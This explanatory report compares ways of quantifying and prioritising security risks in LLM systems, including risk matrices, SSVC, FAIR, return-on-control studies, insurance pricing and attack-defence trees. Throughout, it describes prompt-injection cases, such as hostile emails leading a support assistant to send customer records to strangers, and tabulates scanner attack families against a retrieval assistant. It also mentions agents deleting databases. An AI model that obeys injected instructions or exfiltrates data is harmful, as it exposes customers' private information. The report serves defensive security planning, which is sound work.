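Teams without such estimates often rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. The ratings are ordinal, like AIVSS scores, so the products can rank threats in the wrong order. Suppose one threat has a 60% chance of costing $9,000 and is rated 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact. Another has a 4% chance of costing $900,000 and is rated 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact. The products are 10 and 8, so the first threat ranks higher, even though its expected loss is $5,400 and the second's is $36,000.

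*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sets out a principle from the psychologist S. S. Stevens that helps explain the error. Stevens argued that people should use only statistics that stay the same under any legitimate change of scale. Ratios of lengths pass this test, because a table that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. With ordinal ratings, any relabelling that keeps the order is legitimate. The team could relabel the five levels of impact as 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20, which would change the products from 10 and 8 to 10 and 20 and reverse the ranking. Averaging has the same problem, since the averages would change from 3.5 and 3 to 3.5 and 6.

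Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method for estimating cyber risk in financial terms, accepts ordinal ratings but objects to doing arithmetic on them. In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"*, he adds that a security product may do no such arithmetic but still rely on CVSS scores as a key input.

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that turns likelihood and severity into a label, as in the OWASP Risk Rating. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give two very different risks the same label, or give the smaller risk the higher label. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two environmental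 hazards in the wrong order.

Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix divides likelihood at 50% and loss at $500,000, and labels a threat "low" if it is below both lines and "medium" if it is above only one.

| Threat | Chance per year | Loss | Label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
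| A | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| B | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| C | 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

A team that dealt with the "medium" threats first would leave the largest until last. The pattern is plausible for an LLM system, where clumsy injection attempts may be common and theft of the whole customer database rare.

Weighted scores, which multiply each rating by its supposed importance and add the results, have similar weaknesses. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarises Douglas Hubbard's argument that weighted scores and matrices need caution even though many standards endorse them. The scores and weights can be highly subjective. Hubbard and Dylan Evans returned to the subject in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010).

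The risk practitioner Julian Talbot replies that such findings are mainly valid within the scope of the studies, and that a poorly defined matrix, considered without its inputs, doesn't reflect how people use matrices in practice. That is a fair point about meetings where experts discuss the evidence and use the matrix only to record their conclusion. But Talbot's reply doesn't address Cox's argument that the categories are no basis for allocating money to countermeasures. Even a matrix that ranked every risk correctly would not show what each control costs or how much it would reduce the risk.

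### SSVC starts from the available actions

SSVC avoids arithmetic on ratings by using no numbers. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with CISA, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning behind version 2. "Decisions are not numbers," they write, and converting one to the other causes trouble near the boundaries. CVSS scores are meant to be accurate to within half a point, so by their calculation a flaw scored 8.9 has a 40% chance of actually being critical. SSVC instead starts from a list of possible actions and uses a decision tree to choose one.

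There are separate trees for the organisations that write software and those that run it, because they have different decisions to make. A company running software has four options: defer, act at the next scheduled maintenance, act out of cycle (sooner than usual, with overtime if necessary), or act immediately, even if that means pausing normal operations. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives the current table for such companies, which has four inputs:

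- exploitation: none known, a public demonstration, or active use by attackers
- exposure: small, controlled or open
- automation: whether attackers can reliably automate the attack
- human impact: from low to very high, combining harm to people with harm to the organisation's work.

The support assistant would probably count as having a publicly known method of attack, open exposure and an attack that can be automated. If the team also rated the human impact as high, the table would give "out of cycle". These changes would lead to a different result:

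| Change | Input that changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers start to use the method | Exploitation, to active | Immediate |
| The assistant reads mail only from registered customers | Exposure, to controlled | Scheduled |
| The assistant can't send data outside | Human impact, to low | Scheduled |

The mail filter would probably not change the exposure rating, because CERT/CC counts a mitigation towards "controlled" exposure only if it reliably interrupts the attack, and a campaign of 100 emails would get past this filter 39% of the time. Under SSVC, the restriction would therefore be preferable to the filter, as it is on expected loss. Spring and colleagues reason similarly about attacks that work only occasionally. They rate the technical impact of a low chance of full control as "partial" only if the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to overcome the low odds. That judgement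 would require a number of attempts as well as an ASR.

SSVC also makes some assumptions more visible than CVSS does. Its inputs have no "unknown" value, because Spring and colleagues want analysts to choose a reasonable assumption based on past events and defend it. Organisations can change the decision tree to suit their tolerance for risk, and everybody can see the changes. Flaws that get the same result from the tree count as equally urgent, so a team can handle them in any order.

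However, SSVC can't show how much a control helps. Limiting the assistant to mail from registered customers and blocking it from sending messages externally both move it to "scheduled". If the first control only halved the number of campaigns, about $43,400 of expected yearly loss would remain, compared with $2,200 for the second. The four results are also degrees of urgency, so the team would know how soon to act but not what to do. Spring and colleagues acknowledge that SSVC leaves out the cost of a fix and the chance that the fix itself causes problems. They suggest treating the result as a measure of how urgently an organisation should analyse its overall risk.

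Different people may also reach different results. In a pilot of an early version of SSVC, six analysts rated nine flaws, and Spring and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. Agreement was 0.81 for exploitation but only 0.12 for safety impact, 0.15 for the impact on the organisation's mission and 0.30 for the final decision of a company running the software. Five of the six analysts had helped to write SSVC, which probably raised the agreement. The researchers later revised the definitions but did not repeat the test. Agreement was lowest on the inputs that depend most on local knowledge, and estimating loss in dollars would require much the same knowledge.

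Mansour Bahar and Wazan add that SSVC may work less well where the roles of supplier and user overlap. This is common with LLM systems, since a company that builds an assistant on another firm's model is both supplier and user. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) notes another practical limit, that classifying flaws by hand is slow for organisations with thousands of them.

The US government adopted this approach for its own systems in June, when CISA (2026) issued a directive that sets federal agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the directive's four questions: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. The deadlines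 run from 3 to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. Taking a system off the internet can change its deadline, so the result reflects the effect of at least one control. According to Cybersecurity Dive, agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start working this way.

The directive would be of little help with the support assistant, even if the company followed it voluntarily. The catalogue lists flaws by their public identifiers, and a weakness in an assistant built in-house would normally not have one. There may also be no patch to install, in which case the company would have to choose between controls.

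### Are the inputs just guesses?

Spring and colleagues raise a serious objection to calculations like the one above. They argue that numbers are more useful when data is available and the people involved agree on how to measure, and that managing software flaws meets neither condition. The support team has no good data on how many campaigns it will face, so its figure of 0.5 a year is a guess.

However, a rating also relies on guesses. A team that labels a threat "medium likelihood" has guessed how often it will happen without recording the figure. A team that buys the filter with the lower attack success rate has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that attackers won't send many emails and that every success does the same damage. A colleague can check an explicit estimate, such as 0.5 campaigns a year, against the mail logs and argue for a different number. A manager who wants to launch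 the product could still choose convenient figures, but would have to record them.

A rough range is often enough to choose a control. The number of campaigns multiplies the expected loss under each control equally, so it affects the choice only when the team adds the controls' costs. With the figures above, no control pays for itself if campaigns come less than about once in nine years. The filter is cheapest from there up to about once in four years, the restriction from there up to about four campaigns a year, and both together beyond that. A team that doesn't know whether the true figure is 0.5 or 2 campaigns a year would choose the restriction either way.

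If the range is 0.1 to 2 campaigns a year, each of the first three options is best somewhere within it. The team can then compare what each wrong choice would cost. If it chooses the restriction and the true figure is 0.1, it will spend about $13,000 a year more than it needed to. If it chooses the filter and the true figure is 2, it will lose about $129,000 a year more than with the restriction. Unless the team is nearly certain that campaigns are rare, the restriction is the safer choice.

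The method is weakest for events that are very rare and very costly, where a small change in a guessed probability can reverse the answer. It also treats the number of campaigns as fixed, although attackers may launch more of them once they learn an assistant is easy to fool. Attack-defence trees, which are diagrams of the steps in an attack and the controls against them, can split one large guess into several smaller ones, but each still needs evidence.

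## Can test results be turned into the financial return on a control?

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) used measured success rates, unlike the invented ones in the support team's calculation. They attacked an assistant, repeated the attacks after adding one of three controls, and converted the difference in success rates into dollars saved per dollar spent. The arithmetic is easy to follow and the gaps between the controls are large, but the dollar figures depend on assumptions about cost, frequency and use that the attacks didn't test.

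### Attacks on a small retrieval assistant

The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store for passages related to a question and passes them to the model. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate that much larger model. The store held 100,000 lines of made-up names and US social security numbers. When no line was similar enough to the question, the model answered without the store.

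Moulton and colleagues ran five families of attack with the scanner Garak, and wrote the personal-data probe themselves:

- personal data: requests for the names and numbers in the store
- latent injection: instructions hidden in retrieved text, a form of indirect prompt injection
- prompt injection: instructions typed by the attacker
- divergence: attempts to make the model repeat text that the attacker supplies
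- attack generation: prompts that a second language model writes to provoke failures.

They tested each control on its own. Attribute-based access control checks facts about the user and the request before releasing a document. Redaction, using Microsoft's Presidio software, finds names and other identifying details in retrieved text and replaces them before the model reads it. NeMo Guardrails, from Nvidia, compares the finished answer with a set of rules and substitutes a safe reply if the answer breaks one. These are the numbers of successful attacks:

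| Attack family | Attempts | No control | Access control | Redaction | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Latent injection | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Attack generation | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Redaction stopped every leak of personal data but no injections. NeMo Guardrails stopped almost nothing, though the researchers suggest that more tuning or broader rules might help. Garak's own judges decided every outcome outside the personal-data family. Erez and colleagues found that replacing such judges shifted results by up to 33 points. Shifts of that size are too small to explain a fall from 500 successes to none, but they could easily explain the small changes in divergence.

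### From successes to dollars

The first step turns each count into a probability with Laplace's rule of succession,

P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

where s is the number of successes and n the number of attempts. The rule works as if the testers had seen one extra success and one extra failure. With 50 successes in 50 attempts, it gives 51/52, or 98%. With none in 50, it gives 1/52, or 1.9%, so a short test with no successes never produces a probability of zero.

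The second step assigns a loss to each success. Moulton and colleagues describe the loss with a triangular distribution, which needs only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. For personal data, these are $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. The average of a triangular distribution is the sum of its three values divided by three, so the expected loss without controls is

0.98 × ($5,000 + $50,000 + $500,000) / 3 ≈ $181,000

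The study's own figure of $181,223 comes from a simulation of 10,000 trials. In each trial, the attack succeeds with the Laplace probability, and a successful attack causes a loss drawn at random from the triangular distribution.

The average loss can be calculated without a simulation, but a simulation also shows how much losses vary. Moulton and colleagues plot this as a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability of losing more than any chosen amount. For personal data, their inputs imply that an attempted attack has about a 28% chance of causing a loss above $250,000, or about 0.5% with either access control or redaction in place.

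The last step is to calculate the return on control (RoC) by dividing the saving by the cost of the control, which Moulton and colleagues set at $30,000 in every case.

| Attack family | No control | Access control | Redaction | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 | $180,077 |
| Latent injection | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $73,048 |
| Prompt injection | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $53,613 |
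| Divergence | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,894 |
| Attack generation | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $2,624 |
| Total expected loss | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| Return on control | | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 |

Each dollar spent on access control therefore appears to save nearly $10. Even the 0.05 for NeMo Guardrails is too high. The tool did not reduce the number of successful attacks in any of the five families and increased it for divergence, so an exact calculation gives an expected loss about $100 higher than with no control. The published saving of $1,456 comes from random variation between simulations, which also explains why access control and redaction have different losses for personal data, although both stopped all 50 attacks.

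### What the 9.83 depends on

Moulton and colleagues modelled access control by making the personal records unreachable. The store contained nothing else, so the assistant had nothing left to retrieve, and they didn't measure whether it could still do anything useful. In a real company, an access policy would let some people see some records, and an injection that reached the model while an authorised employee was using it could still retrieve any record that employee is allowed to see. The 9.83 is therefore closer to the return on removing the data altogether. For the support assistant, the equivalent would be to cut off the customer database, which would stop leaks but also stop the assistant from answering most customers.

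Access control's lead over redaction is also hard to interpret. Both controls eliminated the personal-data leaks, and their returns would be practically equal, at 5.94 and 5.89, if only those leaks counted. The whole lead comes from the two kinds of injection. It isn't obvious why making records unreachable would stop an instruction that an attacker types directly into the chat. According to the study's description of its results, access control refused or rewrote requests before they reached the model, which would explain why successes fell from 500 to none. But a control that does this may also refuse honest requests, and the study has no test with them.

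Moulton and colleagues set the costs equal so that differences in RoC would come only from differences in effectiveness. Real costs would differ. Fitting redaction software between a document store and a model may take a few weeks, while access control across a company can require someone to label every document and decide who may read it. Access control has the lower RoC if it costs more than 1.64 times as much as redaction, or about $49,300 against $30,000. But the control with the higher RoC isn't always the better purchase, as the support team's example showed. At one round of attacks a year, access control saves about $115,000 more than redaction, so it is the better choice unless its extra cost exceeds that amount.

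Attack frequency matters more than cost here. The $313,712 is the expected loss from one round of attacks, with one attempt from each of the five families, but Moulton and colleagues describe the $30,000 as an annual cost. The published returns therefore assume one round a year. If a round came only once in ten years, the returns would fall to about 0.98 for access control and 0.60 for redaction. Access control would still rank higher, because frequency multiplies both savings equally, but neither control would pay for itself. Access control breaks even at about one round every 9.8 years, and redaction at about one every six.

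In economic theory, the best amount to spend on security can also be zero. In the model from *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm invests in security only if the capability of its AI system multiplied by the loss from a breach exceeds a threshold. If the potential loss is severe enough and the firm is poorly enough prepared, its best choice is not to deploy the system. RoC can't show that a firm shouldn't deploy, because it compares controls without counting what the assistant earns.

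A persistent attacker would change the figures in the other direction. Access control let through 18 of 160 latent injections, a Laplace-estimated success probability of 11.7%. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 92%. The expected loss from latent injection would rise from the $8,856 in the table to about $67,600, eliminating almost all of the control's benefit against these attacks.

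The small remaining loss from personal data, $3,157, comes entirely from Laplace's rule, because no attack succeeded. If the researchers had made 500 unsuccessful attempts, the probability would have been 0.2% and the expected loss about $370. A team could therefore cut its estimated residual risk by a factor of ten just by running more unsuccessful attacks, without changing the system. The lower estimate would be a reasonable measure of what the team knows, but it would be a mistake to count the difference as a saving.

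The loss ranges come from IBM's 2024 report on the cost of data breaches. Moulton and colleagues don't explain how they derived a separate range for making a model repeat itself from a report on breaches. Adding the losses for the five families together may also count some losses twice, since a prompt injection usually causes harm by extracting data. Removing this overlap would reduce the benefit of access control more than that of redaction, because nearly all of redaction's return comes from personal data.

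Finally, the study compares single controls, not combinations. In its table, access control leaves an expected loss of $18,966 per round, so at one round a year, a second control costing $30,000 couldn't pay for itself even if it removed all the remaining loss. But under a realistic access policy, which lets some staff retrieve records, redaction might be well worth adding for those records.

A company could still use the method, because the code is public and each assumption is a number that anyone can replace. The support team would have to enter its own attack goals, the losses from its own records, real quotes for each control, and a count of the legitimate emails that each control disrupts. The results also suggest that limiting what the model can read works better against this type of attack than checking only its answers. Controls that limited reading made a large difference, while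 one that checked only answers made none, at least as the researchers had set it up. Even the large differences might not hold with a different model or a more skilled attacker.

### A limit as well as a return

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, compares controls for an agent that issues refunds, and includes yearly volumes, control costs and the number of honest requests blocked. All the numbers are synthetic, so they show how to make the comparison but not which control works. The agent would handle 1,644 cases a day. One case in a hundred is an unsafe attempt, and each one that gets through costs $200. The company has set itself a limit of $300,000 in expected losses a year. The calculation is

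expected yearly loss = cases per year × unsafe share × (1 − d) × loss per case

where d is containment, the share of unsafe attempts that the control stops before the money leaves. With no control, the loss is about 600,000 × 0.01 × $200, or $1.2 million. The control therefore has to stop at least 75% of unsafe attempts to stay within the limit. Staff who can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the bad ones among them would stop only 31%, because they would never see most of the cases.

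These are some of the options, with net value measured against handling refunds by hand:

| Option | Expected yearly loss | Yearly cost of control | Net yearly value | Loss within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | $1,200,120 | $0 | $1,200,120 | No |
| Staff review 600 cases a day, the rest go through | $827,820 | $394,200 | $740,220 | No |
| Staff approve every case, 600 cases a day at most | $65,700 | $394,200 | −$21,900 | Yes |
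| Automatic checks, with escalation | $333,033 | $42,568 | $2,009,787 | No |
| Automatic checks, 1,400 cases a day at most | $283,605 | $36,250 | $1,711,497 | Yes |
| Automatic checks, refunds up to $100 | $166,517 | $42,568 | $1,576,244 | Yes |

The two equal figures in the first row are a coincidence. Automatic checks at full volume have the highest net value, but their loss exceeds the limit by 11%, so ranking the options by return alone would select one that breaks the company's rule. Reducing the volume to 1,400 cases a day brings the loss within the limit and costs the company about $298,000 a year in value. Requiring a person to approve every refund is the safest option in the table but loses ten cents on each case. At full volume, the automatic checks would also block 594 legitimate refunds a year, a kind of cost that Moulton and colleagues left out.

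Srivastava also shows why a successful pilot can mislead. At 300 cases a day, the expected loss without a control is $219,000, so the pilot would stay within the limit even if the control did nothing. Under the framework, a control gets credit only for live tests that cover the planned scale, or for smaller tests with a stated and checked allowance for the difference. The credit is based on the lowest effectiveness consistent with the results at 95% confidence. If testers plant 59 unsafe attempts and the control catches all of them, it gets credit for stopping 95%, and if it catches 29 out of 29, it gets credit for 90%.

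The same caution makes little difference to the retrieval study's main result. No leaks in 50 attempts is consistent with a true leak rate as high as 5.8%, which would put the expected loss from personal data at about $10,800, up from about $3,600 under Laplace's rule. Both are far below the $181,000 expected without controls. The stricter method would matter much more when choosing between two controls that both performed well, such as one that let through 0 of 50 attacks and another that let through 1 of 50.

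### FAIR and the number of attacks

Jack Jones's Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) method includes the frequency that the retrieval study lacks. According to *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026), FAIR splits risk into the frequency of losses and their size. The frequency of losses is the number of times a threat arises multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. FAIR expresses the result as a range of possible losses with probabilities attached. A Garak test could supply the chance of success, and the support team's mail logs might supply a rough number of attempts.

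The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* adapts the method to AI. It starts from five sources of risk, such as employees using chatbots without approval, and guides a company through identifying scenarios, quantifying them, finding their main drivers and comparing treatments. Its sample result is a 5% chance in the next year that employees leak sensitive information through an LLM, at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss is $250,000, so a control that halved the probability would be worth up to $125,000 a year. A manager can use that figure in a budget meeting if there is evidence that the control halves the probability.

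That evidence is the weak point. In the FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk*, two practitioners use a library of AI controls to help estimate how susceptible a company is from the strength of its controls. The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* covers risk from suppliers' AI, names prompt injection as a threat, and lists the losses to count, from fines to the cost of replacing a compromised model. None of the three gives a measured effect for any control, so FAIR users would have to get it from tests like the ones on the retrieval assistant.

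Better estimates of loss are also needed. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) proposes studying how data-protection authorities reason about penalties, then adding the likely fines to a FAIR model as secondary losses. It would do the same for losses from unfair decisions. This would improve on a triangular distribution with a guessed maximum, but the total would still cover only what the company pays. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* criticises FAIR for leaving out whatever people can't express in money. For the support assistant, that would include much of the harm to a customer whose private complaint reached a stranger.

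### What insurance premiums could show

Insurers have a direct interest in knowing what a control is worth, because they lose money if they get it wrong. If an insurer took $20,000 a year off the premium of any company that limited its assistant's lookups, the discount would be an outside estimate of the saving.

The market is some way from offering this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents is unpriced and falls under cyber and liability policies that insurers wrote without considering agents. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in finding a gap in the market, but his co-authors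 include university researchers and staff of established insurers.

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but Trout and colleagues argue that claims data on AI agents will go out of date too quickly, because the length of task that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. They advise insurers to price on evaluation scores, which they call "quasi-actuarial data", and to adjust premiums for the safeguards a customer has installed. If insurers do this, early discounts for a control will mostly reflect the test results. The discounts will become independent evidence only when there are enough claims to show whether companies with the control lose less.

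A policy may not cover the loss. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly insurers' public statements. They found that cover for a prompt injection under an ordinary cyber policy can depend on whether the injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. An insurer could well argue that it doesn't, since the email reached the support assistant through the normal channel. Their count of covered threats is an upper bound, because they accepted a mention on a product page as cover without seeing the contract.

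Leung and colleagues recommend "controls before coverage" for systems that, like the support assistant, combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. They regard prompt injection against such systems as a consequence of the design, so by their reasoning the team should restrict the assistant before looking for insurance.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and compares controls in dollars. The paper covers costly mistakes by the agent itself, such as deleting a database, but its method could also apply to attacks that cause the same actions. The method uses fixed rules to score each action in the agent's trace, the record of every tool it called, mainly by how hard the action is to undo. It then combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets to estimate an insurable loss. In a simulated portfolio,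 the average pricing error was $569 per task with this method and $17,700 when everyone using the same product was charged the same price.

More accurate prices did not prevent any losses, and the worst losses stayed as large as before, because a premium only moves them to the insurer. Xu and colleagues then tested a rule that sends an action for review only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. On 1,000 real records from coding agents, the rule reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% and sent 18.8% of cases for review. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but reviewed 51.3% of cases.

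The support team needs this kind of comparison because it sets the cost of human attention against the loss avoided. But the researchers chose the share of a loss that a review prevents, which is a setting in each customer's profile. The 72% therefore shows where reviews are most useful if they work as well as assumed. The dollar amounts come from public incidents because no insurer's claims for AI agents were available, and Xu and colleagues regard the order of the policies as more reliable than the amounts. The scores that trigger a review are also only modestly accurate. They reached 0.637 at telling failed coding tasks from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

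*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard that builds risk assessment, underwriting and compensation into any transaction in which a person pays an agent to do something. This would cover the user's losses after a failure, but the developer would still have to decide how to make failures rarer.

### From benchmark scores to losses from AI-assisted attacks

Researchers have tried a similar conversion for criminals who use LLMs as hacking tools, where the test score measures how much the model helps the attacker instead of how weak the defender is. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) pointed out that no cybersecurity benchmark linked its scores to concrete threats, such as whether a model could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published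 nine risk models intended to make this link (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*).

Each model covers one scenario, such as phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small companies, or sabotage of infrastructure. The calculation is

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, so the chance of success is the product of each step's chance. If an attack has three steps and each works half the time, it succeeds 12.5% of the time. An AI tool that raises one step's chance to 75% raises the whole attack's chance to 18.75%.

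Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI, from crime statistics, case studies and expert review. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), uses "baseline" for this estimate and "marginal risk" for the amount that AI adds. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if the attacker had a model able to solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. A simulation combines the estimates and the experts' uncertainty ranges into a distribution of yearly losses.

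With the best scores of autumn 2025, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The estimates for these two scenarios were based on the assumption that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also had narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded rare, very large losses and so lowered the average.

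The results depend heavily on whether human experts or a language model made the estimates. Nine human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because each had to make about 50 estimates and revise them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer in the roles of five different experts. In the scenario that both groups covered, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons, the increase in total loss was more than ten times larger with the human estimates. The model's estimates for the other eight scenarios could therefore be far too low, though agreement with nine people would not have proved them right.

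These models do not compare controls. Murray and colleagues leave out new defences because they think attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and they assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions but think the relative results could help defenders set priorities. For example, AI seems to help attackers most with getting in, running their code and causing the final damage. This can help defenders decide where to look, but the step where AI helps attackers most may be expensive to block.

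The researchers suggest adding a factor to the model for the chance that an attacker gets past an AI developer's safeguards. A defender could account for a company's own controls the same way. Because the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps, a control that halves the chance of any one necessary step halves the expected loss. Among controls with equal effects, the cheapest would be the best choice, unless attackers have another route that avoids the step it protects.

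## Can scoring attack paths show where a control matters most?

An attack-defence tree is meant to show how a system fits together, and therefore whether attackers have another route. The attacker's goal is at the top, the steps that lead to it are underneath, and each control is attached to the step it hinders. Some steps are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them, while others are all necessary, sometimes in a fixed order. Suppose an attacker wants the support assistant to send a customer's record to a stranger. Hostile text has to reach the model, either by email or through the company's web contact form, and the model then has to look up the record and send it out. A mail filter hinders one of the two entrances, while a ban on sending data outside the company hinders a step that every route includes.

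*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) draws such trees for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. The assistant has a web application, a store of patient records, an LLM, outside services such as translators, and an orchestrator, the software that plans tasks and passes them between the other parts. Each tree covers one of three attacker goals: unsafe medical guidance, leaked records, and loss of access to records. The assistant is a typical design rather than a running product, and nobody attacked it. The method is for the early stage of a project, before there is anything to attack.

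### From a single step to a path score

Each path has preconditions, which are the things that must already have gone wrong, and then an execution step, which is the main attack. Every step gets an exploitability score, E, the part of a CVSS score that covers how easy a flaw is to exploit:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are the CVSS ratings for attack vector (AV), attack complexity (AC), privileges required (PR) and user interaction (UI). CVSS assigns a fixed weight to each rating. For example, stealing a clinician's login can be done over a network (0.85), is simple (0.77), requires low privileges (0.62) and needs no action from anyone else (0.85), so E is about 2.84. A control that raises the attack complexity from low to high changes 0.77 to 0.44 and lowers E to 1.62. The highest possible E is 3.89, for a simple network attack that needs no account and no action from anyone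 else.

Scoring a whole path takes six steps:

1. Find a published software flaw that resembles each step in the tree, and copy its four ratings. These flaws come from the public CVE list, which gives each known flaw an identifier.
2. Where steps are alternatives, keep the highest E, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
3. Where steps are all necessary, keep the lowest E, because the hardest step holds the attacker back.
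4. Replace the complexity rating of the execution step with the rating that most of the preconditions have. If they split evenly, use "high".
5. Compare the E of the preconditions with the E of the execution step, and take the lower as the E of the path.
6. Add the impact once, at the goal. Each tree has one kind of damage rated high, such as confidentiality for leaked records, which adds 3.6 points.

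Adding impact only at the goal avoids counting the same damage at every step. It also lets a step that appears in several trees keep the same E in all of them.

For prompt injection aimed at unsafe guidance, the attacker first needs to control what the model reads. The tree has five ways to do this: hijacking a user's computer (E = 3.89), stealing a login (2.84), being a malicious user with an account (2.84), intercepting the web session (2.22) or stealing an access key (2.07). Four of the five have low complexity, so the injection does too, and its E is 3.89, equal to the highest of the five. Adding 3.6 and rounding up gives the path a score of 7.5, or "high".

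When an LLM attack has no close match among published flaws, Nagaraja and Bahsi adapt the ratings of a flaw with a similar point of entry and similar preconditions, and document their reasoning. For prompt flooding, in which an attacker overwhelms the model with requests, the flaw they chose had no official CVSS 3.1 score, so they derived the ratings themselves. They also use one flaw to represent weak authentication in both chat sessions and the orchestrator's interfaces. Borrowing ratings is a reasonable way to begin when no system exists, but the two decimal places in E come from the formula and don't indicate how well the borrowed flaw fits the attack.

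### Thirteen of fifteen paths tie

Thirteen of the 15 paths in the three trees have the maximum E of 3.89 and a score of 7.5. The exceptions are interception of the web session, at 5.9, and prompt flooding, at 6.5. A hospital using these scores to decide what to fix first would rank almost all the paths equally.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's scores suggest that CVSS separates threats less well once the scorer joins them into paths through a whole system. They argue the opposite in reply to Mansour Bahar and Wazan, who found that most CVSS factors barely vary between individual attacks on LLMs. Nagaraja and Bahsi's 15 paths score from 5.9 to 7.5, while Mansour Bahar and Wazan's individual attacks scored from 5.3 to 9.3. Part of the reason is that only the highest-scoring alternative counts toward the path score. The five preconditions for prompt injection range from 2.07 to 3.89, for example, but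 only the 3.89 is used. A tree with more alternatives is more likely to contain at least one with the maximum possible score.

Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the "striking concentration" of scores around 7.5. They attribute it to rating one kind of damage as high in every tree and to their choice of scenarios, which are serious network attacks on a system with no controls yet. They add that the trees still show the weak points in each path and that the scores spread out once controls are in place. The trees do show weak points, such as users' devices for prompt injection and the integrity of task data for orchestration errors, but an engineer would learn this from the diagrams without any scores.

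*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), a companion study of the same assistant, used an earlier method that separated the same threats better. It rated likelihood from 1 to 5 by how much medical and technical knowledge an attack would take. Prompt injection got a 4 and orchestration errors a 2 or 3, although both score 7.5 under CVSS. The study then multiplied likelihood by impact, which can put risks in the wrong order, but its likelihood ratings still distinguish threats that CVSS scores the same.

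The trees also show which weaknesses several paths share. Weak authentication is a precondition in ten of the 15 paths, and prompt injection appears in all three trees. But a common weakness isn't necessarily a choke point, which is a step the attacker can't avoid. In the seven paths to loss of access, weak authentication is one of five alternatives, and another, an input interface with no limit on traffic, also has an E of 3.89. Fixing authentication alone would therefore leave all seven scores unchanged.

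### Comparing sets of controls

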